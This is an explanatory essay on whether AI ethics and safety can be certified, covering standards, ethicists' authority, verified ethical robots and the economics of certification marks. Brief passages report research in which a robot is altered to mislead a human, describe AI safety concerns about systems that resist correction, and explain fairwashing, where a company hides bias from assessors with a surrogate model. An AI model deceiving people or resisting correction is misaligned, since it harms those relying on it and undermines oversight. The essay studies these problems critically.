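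Suppose the maker of the hiring classifier holds this certificate. An auditor may have found a fairness evaluation in the company's files and confirmed that a manager read it and responded. But the standard sets no pass mark for the evaluation, so the company could record that its classifier rejects half of the suitable applicants, judge this acceptable and keep its certificate. Auditors also check only a sample of files, so a company with twenty products may sell one whose file no auditor has read.

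Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments and rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on outside assurance and on coverage of a system's life cycle. They rated it "none" on impact, because a system can meet the standard and still bring its users no measurable benefit. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has someone responsible for dealing with problems, but it gives an employer choosing between two classifiers almost no evidence of which one works better.

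### IEEE CertifAIEd

CertifAIEd certifies both products and people. To certify a product, a company first agrees the scope of the assessment with IEEE. An ethics profile of the system then determines which criteria apply from four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The company collects evidence for each criterion and, with feedback from an assessor, writes a "Case for Ethics". According to IEEE, a separate certifier then reviews it independently and grants the mark. Vienna was the first city to earn it.

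Although the certificate is for a product, much of the assessment concerns the organisation. IEEE describes the process as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. The transparency criteria list six factors that promote transparency and three that hinder it. The first of the six is the organisation's governance, capability and maturity, including its good faith. Another is confidence in how the system behaves, which a maker can support with simulations. The three hindrances are deceptive or hidden behaviour, fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets. A company's reasons for withholding information therefore count as evidence, which would be hard to include in a test of the program alone.

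IEEE also licenses individuals to carry out basic reviews of products. It states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for its product certification, so a buyer needs to check which of the two a seller has.

The requirements for professionals are lighter. IEEE requires a course, an exam and at least one year of work experience using AI. The certificate lasts three years, and a public register lists the holders. Non-members pay $649 for the exam and certificate, and $799 for the self-study course. Intended candidates include developers, lawyers, insurance underwriters and human-resources staff. A separate IEEE master class covers writing and evaluating a Case for Ethics, which is closer to the work an ethicist does.

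Ryan Calo, a law professor who belonged to the IEEE initiative's law committee, publicly disavowed the programme's forerunner when it started in 2018. "You simply cannot certify ethics," he wrote. John Havens, the initiative's director, told the privacy association IAPP that "ethics" here meant accountability more than morals or cultural values, including whether a company was building what it had said it would. That is reasonable to certify, but a recruiter who sees "certified in AI ethics" on a CV is unlikely to read it that way.

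### Ethical AI certificates for the media

The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), which audits publishers' circulation figures, runs an ethical AI certification that covers policies, disclosure, rights, human oversight, bias, privacy, training and risk management. The publisher completes a checklist and supplies documents. If AAM finds gaps, it advises on how to close them and gives the publisher time to do so. It names only the companies that pass, and reviews them every year.

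AAM requires each publisher to appoint an "AI Disclosure Lead", who advises colleagues on when to tell readers that a machine made something. The auditor confirms who this person is and reads the job description and the organisation chart. The assessment therefore at least covers the ethicist's position, unlike the IEEE exam. The auditor can learn from the chart that the lead reports to the head of marketing, but not whether anybody has ever changed an article because the lead objected.

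AAM does check some results. Its auditors sample AI-generated content to see whether it has the required labels. For bias, they check only that companies that train or modify models have controls in place, which is a much weaker test. The difference matters for Integral Ad Science, the first company to earn the certificate, because labels on articles have little to do with how well its AI models work. The company reports using these models to analyse up to 280 billion advertising interactions a day, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft, Google, IAS Enforcing AI Ethics*.

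The scheme is spreading. The Alliance for Audited Media (2026) opened it to all member publishers in April as part of their membership, and in October ABC UK, a British media auditor, announced a partnership to offer it internationally.

### Training in ethical judgement

A personal certificate would be worth more if it showed that the holder could work through an unfamiliar case. The training framework in Prégent and Grinbaum's *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) comes closer to this than a multiple-choice exam would. It aims to teach trainees to identify ethical concerns in a project, connect each concern to a recognised requirement such as privacy, choose practical measures, and reason about conflicts between requirements.

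Trainees practise on invented cases in three-hour sessions. In one, a self-driving taxi collects a patient from a hospital entrance in the rain and blocks an approaching ambulance for two minutes, until a remote operator moves it. Groups of up to seven people decide what went wrong in the design and choose at most eight measures from a long list. Without the limit, some participants choose dozens. A group may also conclude that the company should abandon the product, if it can explain why no measure would be enough.

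Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions in 2026 with 432 participants, of whom 250 were engineering students in one French pilot and only 15 were working AI researchers and engineers. They did not assess what participants had learned, but their observations are still useful to anyone designing an exam. Participants raised ethical questions easily but struggled to turn concerns into measures. Lawyers tended to begin with privacy and discrimination, and engineers with robustness. Some groups still disagreed at the end.

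Disagreement of this kind makes grading harder. An examiner who requires the approved answer will fail competent people, while one who marks only the quality of the reasoning might pass two candidates who would give a company opposite advice about the same product. Examiners in medicine and law face some of the same difficulty, but they have more settled practice to judge candidates against.

### What an ethicist does at work

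The job has no standard title. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call the people who hold it "ethics owners", because companies say that whoever is responsible for a project "owns" it. An ethics owner might review planned products, work out whom they could harm, recommend changes to data or thresholds, and train colleagues. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft European standard, would make the role more uniform. It groups competences into knowledge, skills and attitudes, and describes how the role fits into different organisations. DIN issued a German edition of the draft in March 2026.

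Researchers have mostly studied ethics owners in Silicon Valley. In *Ethics Owners* (2020), Moss and Metcalf used interviews and observation to identify six tensions in the work. For instance, ethics owners have information about a product's users but must also consider people who never use it, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's classifier. Ethics also depends on context, which makes it hard to apply the same solution across a company, let alone an industry.

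Ali and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when an ethics worker recommends a change. They spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars, and interviewed 25 people. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers but often didn't act on their advice. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their bosses judged them on launches. Teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. One former ethics worker, whom the study calls Morgan, said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" if that meant delaying a launch. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part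 of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another worker, Dave, started the ethics programme at a company but left because he had no protection and expected to become the whistle-blower if something went wrong.

Ethics workers had more success when a team consulted them early or when they presented a problem as one of product quality. One of them rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. When the workers recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Products therefore still need their own criteria, even if the ethicist is certified.

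Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused to be interviewed because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Their study shows how companies can sideline an ethicist, but 25 interviews can't establish how often this happens. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors reported having made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure would include auditors who had only one recommendation ignored, so it doesn't measure how often clients ignore recommendations.

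A 2025 study cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues had similar findings. Based on a review of 435 AI audit tools and interviews with 35 practitioners, it found that many tools help people evaluate systems but that the institutions needed to act on the results are missing.

### Ethics teams that companies closed

A company can also remove its ethicists. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team (in November 2023), Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams under commercial pressure. Google had earlier dismissed Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) uses their dismissal to illustrate the limits of ethics work inside companies.

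A company that closes its ethics or safety team may have stopped doing the work, or it may have moved the staff into product groups, where they could be more useful. Customers can't easily find out which has happened. An annual review would miss a team that closed the month after the auditor's visit, unless the scheme required the company to report such changes at once.

### An ethicist who is overruled

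Suppose the maker of the hiring classifier employs an ethicist with a valid personal certificate. Two weeks before release, the sales team asks to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 because customers dislike receiving unsuitable CVs. The ethicist calculates that this will double the number of suitable applicants the program rejects. She objects in writing, the product manager overrules her, and the product goes on sale.

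An AI ethicist who opposed a product's release keeps her certificate, and rightly so, since she did her job well. The company can still truthfully advertise that a certified AI ethicist reviewed the product. An employer who reads this will probably assume that she approved of it, so her certificate makes the product look better.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is somewhat more useful here. If the certified management system works as intended, the company has a record of the objection, the manager who rejected it and perhaps the reasons. That record would help a court or regulator later, but not the applicants whom the program rejects in the meantime.

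An ethicist's competence affects a product only if somebody has to act on her conclusions. A defender of personal certificates could reply that companies should sometimes overrule their ethicists. An ethicist might be too cautious, or might underestimate the time it takes to read hundreds of unsuitable CVs. Since trained people disagree about such cases, giving one of them an absolute veto would be hard to justify. This is a fair point about how to run a company, but a defender who makes it concedes that the certificate is not evidence about the product.

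Older professions often solve this by law. In many places a builder can't go ahead with certain structures until a licensed engineer has signed the drawings, so an engineer who refuses to sign can hold up the work. The EU AI Act gives ethicists no such power. A company could give its ethicist a weaker version of it by letting only a named executive outside the product team overrule the ethicist, and by requiring that executive to give written reasons, which the certifier would read at the next review.

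### Process and outcome

An ethicist may approve a bad classifier even if everyone follows the ethicist's advice. In *Transparency for AI systems* (2024), Buijsman argues that knowing how developers built a system is not enough to predict its properties. For example, the developers of SMIRK, the simulated braking system, followed a demanding method, but only the test counts showed that it missed the construction worker too often.

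The objection is weaker when the duty is itself to follow a process. An employer that rejects an applicant by machine arguably owes her a way to complain and an answer from a person who has read her complaint, even if the rejection was correct. An inspector can check whether the employer has met that duty by examining its complaints procedure, but not by examining the system's confusion matrix. Buijsman accepts part of this, since he also criticises existing outcome-based approaches for leaving out steps that affect whether people see a system as legitimate.

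But a written procedure is poor evidence that an organisation fulfils even these duties. Papakonstantinou and colleagues quote Buijsman's criticism that process-based approaches fail to show "how successfully citizens' voice is heard and considered". An assessor can find this out by filing a test complaint, or by checking how many complaints arrived, how long the answers took and how many decisions changed. If 4,000 applicants complained and the company changed no decisions, the assessor should read a sample of the files before accepting that the company considered the complaints.

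### What a personal certificate would have to examine

To test judgement, a certifier could give candidates a file on an unfamiliar product that leaves some of its problems unmentioned, then ask what they would change and what would make them oppose release. Two examiners should mark each answer separately. If they often disagree about who passes, the exam isn't yet reliable.

A certifier needs evidence from the workplace to judge whether an ethicist has authority there. It could ask which ten products she reviewed most recently, when she first saw each one, what she objected to and what the company did. It should also interview the product managers, who may remember events differently. A company that has never changed or delayed a product after an objection might have excellent products, but it would need to show the certifier why the objections were unfounded.

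The ethicist's independence depends on who sets her pay, who can dismiss her and whether she can reach the board without going through the product team. It also depends on whether she may speak to the certifier in confidence. Confidentiality agreements like those Ali and colleagues encountered could prevent this.

An ethicist keeps her judgement when she changes employers, but her authority and independence depend on her post. A certificate covering all three would have to name her employer as well as her, and lapse when she changed jobs or the company reorganised her team. The intern who had three bosses in three months would have had to renew a three-year certificate of this kind before the end of the summer.

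## The case that ethics and safety are the wrong words for a classifier

If people make all the moral choices behind a classifier, a badge that calls the classifier itself "ethical" seems to describe the wrong thing. Some philosophers would drop the word for this reason, and some AI safety researchers have a similar objection to "safe". The argument about ethics is short:

1. A certificate that a machine is ethical attests that the machine makes sound moral judgements.
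2. A classifier makes no moral judgements.
3. An ethics certificate for a classifier therefore has nothing to attest.

The first premise uses "ethical" in the machine-ethics sense. On a bag of coffee, the word describes how a company treats its growers, and IEEE's CertifAIEd uses it in roughly this way. But a buyer could easily believe that software advertised as ethical weighs right and wrong, which no one would believe of coffee. The argument is therefore stronger against the label than against the assessment behind it.

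The second premise depends on what would count as a moral judgement in a machine.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed the usual classification. In his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), an *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), as normal adult humans do.

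Moor thinks machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, which act from ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them. Four familiar products fit his classes roughly as follows.

| System | Kind of agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Impact, or implicit | Implicit if its designers limited how much genuine mail it may lose |
| Hiring classifier | Impact, or implicit | Implicit if somebody set the threshold with applicants' interests in mind |
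| Care robot that reminds patients to take medicine | Implicit, or explicit | Explicit if it weighs a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose |
| General assistant | Implicit, arguably explicit | Training makes it refuse some requests, and it can also argue about a dilemma |

The general assistant is the hardest to place. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) counts most current AI, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit because designers hard-code its limits. That describes a spam filter better than a chatbot, whose refusals come largely from training. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) counts a machine as explicit if it acts "as if it had" general principles, and says the difference between implicit and explicit may be one of degree. Moor would judge a machine mainly by the justifications it gives. A chatbot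 can often give a good justification, but even a persuasive one may not describe how the program reached its answer.

No such difficulty arises for the hiring classifier. It returns a score and offers no reasons, so it is at most an implicit agent.

### Proving that a robot follows its rule

Researchers have tried to establish that a machine is ethical in the strict sense, and their work shows what a certificate of ethics could cover. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the "ethical governor", a separate component that checks each action an autonomous weapon is about to take and blocks any that would violate the laws of war. Alan Winfield and colleagues later built a governor called a consequence engine for small mobile robots. The engine simulates every action open to the robot and scores the result for each party as 0 if the party is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.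 If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it takes the action safest for the human, even if that means bumping into them.

Other robots played the humans and headed for the hole. The robot diverted a single "human" every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) wanted proof as well as test results. They used model checking, in which a program works through every possible run of a system and checks whether a logical statement holds in all of them. The method needs a finite number of situations, so they rewrote the engine and replaced the laboratory floor with a simulated five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards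 the hole.

The researchers could not prove that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the program has registered that a human is in danger and that the robot has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. This held for both humans, yet the second one fell in 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, and whenever the second human needed help, the hole was in the way. A certifier could truthfully state that the robot rescues everyone it can safely reach, but a buyer would not learn from this that the robot's own route put one person out of reach.

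Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. The engine chose an action that would put a human in the hole only when every other action would too. This result is more general, but it covers only predicted outcomes, so a poor simulator would undermine it. The engine also looks only one action ahead and treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that someone else has to set the priorities beforehand.

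### A verified rule and a right action

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how a correctly implemented rule went wrong. They had programmed a simulated smart home to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that can permit an action with both good and bad effects, but not if the bad effect is the means to the good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

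Then they simulated a fire at night. People needed the lights on to see their way out. The lights were therefore a bad effect that served as the means to a good one, so the program, applying the principle exactly as written, forbade the evacuation.

The designers had expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate. They first disagreed about how to repair the model. They now lean towards treating the electricity use as a consequence of the lights being on, which would remove it from the chain that leads to the rescue. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected isn't enough, since many of them would have approved this model without spotting the problem.

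Engineers call the two questions here verification (did we build the system correctly?) and validation (did we build the correct system?). Model checking helps with validation only where people already agree on the answer. For example, Dennis, Fisher and others checked that an uncrewed aircraft would make an emergency landing on a public road only if no empty field was available. For real dilemmas, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions an "ethical Turing test", proposed by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson and others, which compares the machine's choice with an ethicist's. Assessors using this test would face the same disagreements that make ethics exams hard to grade.

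Formal proof is also mostly limited to machines with written rules. *Engineering Moral Machines* (Fisher, List and colleagues) reports on a 2016 seminar that compared such machines with ones that learn morality from examples. An assessor can only test the machines that learn, much as one tests a program that reads mammograms, and the examples must already have agreed moral answers.

Even a sound result is easy to undo. In Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), one robot helped another, which stood in for a human, choose which of two buttons carried a reward. The helper predicted the results of five possible actions and picked the one with the best outcome for the human. Changing a single line of code made it maximise its own reward instead. Another change to the same line reversed the sign of the human's value, and the robot began pointing to the wrong button.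 Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that people must remain responsible for robots and that preventing misuse takes legislation. A certificate for an ethical robot should therefore identify the exact version of its software.

All these machines are narrow. One keeps people out of a hole and another helps with a guessing game, yet their programs compare actions by an explicit ethical rule, which Dennis and Fisher count as explicit ethics. (Moor's own definition is more demanding because it involves a variety of situations.) Explicit moral reasoning therefore doesn't require generality. The argument against ethics certificates applies to the hiring classifier because its program contains no moral reasoning, regardless of how many tasks it can do.

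### The moral weighting in a threshold

The second premise is literally true of most classifiers, but it leaves out the threshold. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a woman has breast cancer, and a clinic considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm. The expected harm is 9*p* if the clinic doesn't recall her and 1 − *p* if it does. Recalling her is better when 9*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 0.1.

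Doctors make the same trade without a formula. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calculates that a ratio of four to one would give a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* covers the general problem of how to make the best decision when some mistakes are worse than others.

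Assessors can also run the calculation backwards to find the values behind a threshold. For a hiring classifier, a threshold of 0.5 implies that rejecting a suitable applicant and forwarding an unsuitable one are equally bad. At 0.7, the setting the sales team wanted, forwarding an unsuitable applicant is treated as about 2.3 times (7/3) as bad as rejecting a suitable one.

This works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and in the invented test of 1,000 applications they were not. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removed 50 suitable and 60 unsuitable applicants, so only 45% of the applicants scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 were suitable. The change is worth making only if reading one unsuitable CV is at least five-sixths as bad as losing one suitable applicant. Reading an unsuitable CV takes a recruiter a few minutes, so it is hard to see how anyone could accept that exchange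 while giving much weight to the applicants' own interest in getting the job.

The classifier only compares a score with a threshold, but the threshold reflects a moral weighting that somebody either chose or left at the default of 0.5. In Moor's terms, a program whose threshold was deliberately chosen to protect applicants would be an implicit ethical agent, while an identical program whose default was never examined would be an impact agent. An assessor could not tell them apart by testing and would have to ask who set the threshold and why.

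The consequence engine is much like a classifier in that it also depends on numbers people picked (0, 4 and 10). The engine uses them to compare actions while the robot is running, whereas a classifier's designers make the comparison beforehand and store only the result. The conclusion that there is nothing to certify is therefore too strong. An assessor can establish what weighting a classifier applies, who approved it and whether the program in use still applies it. But "ethical" is a poor name for that finding, because a program can correctly apply a bad weighting.

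### Whether anyone should build moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, would go further and stop companies, at least for now, from selling machines they claim have ethical reasoning skills. They define an artificial moral agent as a machine that reasons about moral questions on its own, beyond matters of safety and security. They examine the reasons people give for building one and reject them all.

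One reason given for building ethics into machines is that robots will inevitably enter hospitals, homes and battlefields. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the operator makes the decision. People don't expect a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics either, though its handlers train it to behave safely.

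Engineers already prevent harm without giving machines moral reasoning. They put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, or restrict where people use a machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore argue that if a robot is given moral reasoning only to stop it from hurting people, it should be called a safe robot. They quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who describes "moral" as a linguistic Trojan horse because it brings in human concepts that have no counterpart in the computer. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), an extension of the ethical governor, takes this vocabulary further by using the term "mechanical guilt" for a running total of how far a system's behaviour has departed from what is acceptable.

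They also doubt that a machine should refuse requests in order to prevent misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser won't let it start. This is a good example of how hard such decisions are, but it also counts against simple devices. A breathalyser lock applies a threshold without any moral reasoning, and its designers have already decided that the car won't start for her.

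Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that, without an agreed standard of moral truth, nobody could confirm the hope that machines would be better moral reasoners than people. People who handed their moral decisions to machines might also lose the skill of making them.

In reply, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group that includes Winfield, count a machine as an artificial moral agent if it is explicitly ethical or implicitly ethical, meaning that its designers built it to avoid unethical consequences. A classifier with a carefully chosen threshold could meet that definition, so the dispute is partly about words. *Making moral machines* reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that there are strong reasons to continue developing such agents responsibly.

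The distinction between situation and role is still the most useful part of the critique, though it works less well for hiring than for emergency calls. Corti informs an operator who is already on the line, while the hiring classifier rejects people whose applications no recruiter will read. The employer has given a role with moral consequences to a program that can't reason morally, a combination that van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't discuss. Dropping the word "ethical" would make the badge more accurate, but somebody would still have to check how the program performs in that role.

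### Two meanings of "safe"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins offer "safe" as the modest alternative, but some AI safety researchers would object to that word too, because they reserve "AI safety" for the problem of very capable systems that might pursue harmful goals or resist correction. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) documents this usage in research papers and several organisations' mission statements. In an extreme version, the post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* calls an artificial general intelligence safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

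Mammography classifiers make no plans and can't resist being switched off, so all of them are safe in this sense, even one that misses half of all cancers. A "safe AI" mark would therefore be true but useless. It could also mislead, because a legislator who sees certified "safe AI" in hospitals might conclude that engineers know how to make AI safe in general. Critics who suspect companies of encouraging this impression call the practice safety-washing.

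Product-safety engineers can reply that their field used the word "safety" first. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. By this definition, a program that misses half of all cancers is unsafe, and a clinic has good reason to want a certificate. Policymakers use the word similarly. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the use of "safety" in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to conventional safety science.

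Harding and Kirk-Giannini also favour a broad meaning. They argue that AI safety should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. They fear that a narrower definition would lead policymakers to leave out experts whose work could prevent harm. They object to defining the field by engineering methods, because that would exclude philosophical work and proposals for regulation. Their definition also concerns which research belongs to a field, so accepting it doesn't settle when a product should be called "safe".

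The engineers' definition works poorly for hiring, because ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A suitable applicant whom a program rejects has usually suffered none of these. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure to widen the definition for AI, particularly to include the ways it can reinforce systemic harms. Until standards bodies agree on a wider definition, "safe" has a reasonably clear meaning for a program that reads mammograms but not for one that reads CVs.

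### Wording that both sides could accept

In product safety, ISO/IEC already advises writers of standards to avoid "safe" as an adjective where it adds no useful information, because the public tends to take it as a promise of protection from every hazard. It recommends naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. The same approach works for AI, for the word "ethical" as well as "safe".

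| Product | Instead of | A certificate could say |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography classifier | "Safe AI" | Tested for missed cancers and false alarms at a threshold of 0.1, on images from the scanners listed |
| Hiring classifier | "Ethical AI" | Tested for missed applicants: forwards 75% of those whom recruiters judged suitable, at a threshold of 0.5, for office jobs |
| Robot with a consequence engine | "Ethical robot" | Verified to rank predicted harm to people above predicted harm to the robot |

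AI safety researchers should have no objection to these statements, since none implies that anyone has solved the problem of controlling more capable systems. The engineers would stop using an adjective that their own guide discourages. Buyers would learn which mistakes the assessor looked for and could ask about the others.

Sellers have the most to lose, because "tested for missed applicants" is a weaker slogan than "ethical AI". Many would be tempted to print the careful statement in the certificate and keep "ethical AI" on the web page. A certification body could prevent this by making the exact statement a condition of using its mark and withdrawing the mark from sellers who paraphrase the statement.

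## The case that certification becomes box-checking

A certification body that withdraws its mark from a seller loses that seller's fees. Sceptics about AI certification start from conflicts of interest like this. They can accept that a competent assessor could test a hiring classifier properly and report the result carefully, but they doubt that assessors will keep doing so once certification is a business. They expect certification to become box-checking, where companies meet a scheme's written requirements without achieving what those requirements are for.

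### The assessed company as customer

Suppose the maker of the hiring classifier asks two assessors for quotes. One wants to collect a thousand fresh applications and run the classifier on them. The other offers to review the maker's own test report for a third of the price. Both certificates would look the same on the maker's web page, so the maker has good reason to choose the cheaper one even if its classifier is excellent. If enough makers do this, the stricter assessor has to relax its test or find other work, even if nobody lies or takes a bribe.

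This arrangement, in which the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and receives the report, is common well beyond AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounting, food safety, carbon offsets and the environmental standard ISO 14001 as examples. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the auditors' incentives.

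Assessors have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to be careful where failures come to light. When a lift falls, people ask who inspected it, and if the products an assessor approves keep failing, buyers will stop trusting its mark and makers will stop paying for it. Defenders of certification can point to this pressure, but it is weaker for hiring software. A suitable applicant whom a classifier rejects rarely finds out that the program made a mistake, and the employer never learns how she would have done in the job, so an assessor could be wrong for years without damaging its reputation.

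### Requirements that are easy to document

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as audits spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's control systems instead of its work. An auditor would struggle to judge a doctor's diagnoses, for example, but can easily confirm that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing them. Organisations then put their effort into producing records that auditors could check. At the extreme, the audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders whether or not the work is good.

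AI certification schemes could become box-checking without anyone intending it. Assessors will disagree about whether a classifier treats men and women fairly, and makers will appeal against the assessors' decisions, but nobody will dispute whether the maker has a signed fairness policy. A scheme owner who wants fewer disputes will therefore tend to replace judgements about products with checks on documents.

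Cihon and colleagues, in their review of AI certification, identify two common failures, which researchers on organisations call "decoupling". In the first, a company is certified but doesn't follow the required practice. It might write a procedure for human review of rejected applicants and never assign anyone to carry it out. In the second, the company follows the practice, but the practice doesn't achieve its goal. Its staff might review every rejection and uphold every one because they see only the classifier's score. A surprise inspection would reveal the first failure but not the second, because the second company does everything the scheme requires.

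The record of certified aircraft software shows that paperwork can be more than a ritual. But investigators publish their findings after a crash, so people in aviation notice when a requirement doesn't work.

### Why weak companies want a mark

A certification mark is supposed to solve Akerlof's "market for lemons" problem, but a mark that is easy to get can make the problem worse. A company with a doubtful product gains much more from a badge than a well-known company with satisfied customers, which buyers already trust. If the scheme barely checks its applicants, the companies with doubtful products therefore have the most reason to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

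Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on websites. His measure of whether a mark is informative is simple. A mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(mark | trustworthy) > P(mark | untrustworthy)

Edelman studied TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. To find out which sites deserved trust, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose programs gave each web form a separate email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. The programs also installed any software a site offered on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. He compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

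| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. Edelman's condition fails for TRUSTe, since untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have its seal. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

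TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's finding, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. Even if a scheme turns away 12% of applicants, the sites it certifies can still be worse than average if bad sites are much more likely to apply.

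TRUSTe could have made a better objection, that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. The rules concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, and didn't limit the emails it sent or the software it offered. One certified site that promised free gifts had a privacy policy that allowed it to pass on users' addresses. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. The site may have followed TRUSTe's rules. If so, the scheme failed in the second way Cihon and colleagues describe, where the required practice is followed but doesn't achieve its goal. Either way, visitors who took the seal as a sign of a decent business were wrong.

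TRUSTe also did little after granting a seal. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

Edelman predicted that a lax scheme would get worse, because its first members would give it a good name that others could exploit. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He lacked older data, so he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. Still, the trend is a reason not to judge a new AI mark by the well-known companies that earn it first.

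The study has other limits. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He compared sites at one point in time, so he couldn't establish whether certification changed their behaviour. BBBOnLine's better result is weak evidence that stricter checks work. Three of its members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail, but it built up a backlog, certified only a few hundred sites and eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

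### Safety-washing and fairwashing

Safety-washing means presenting something as progress on safety when it isn't. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rose along with their general capability. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The maker of a hiring classifier could similarly advertise an increase in accuracy as an increase in fairness.

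Fairwashing means making an unfair system look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) how a company could do this with a second, simpler model that imitates most of the unfair system's decisions but appears less biased. The company presents the second model as an explanation of how the real system works, and an assessor who receives only the explanation cannot discover the difference.

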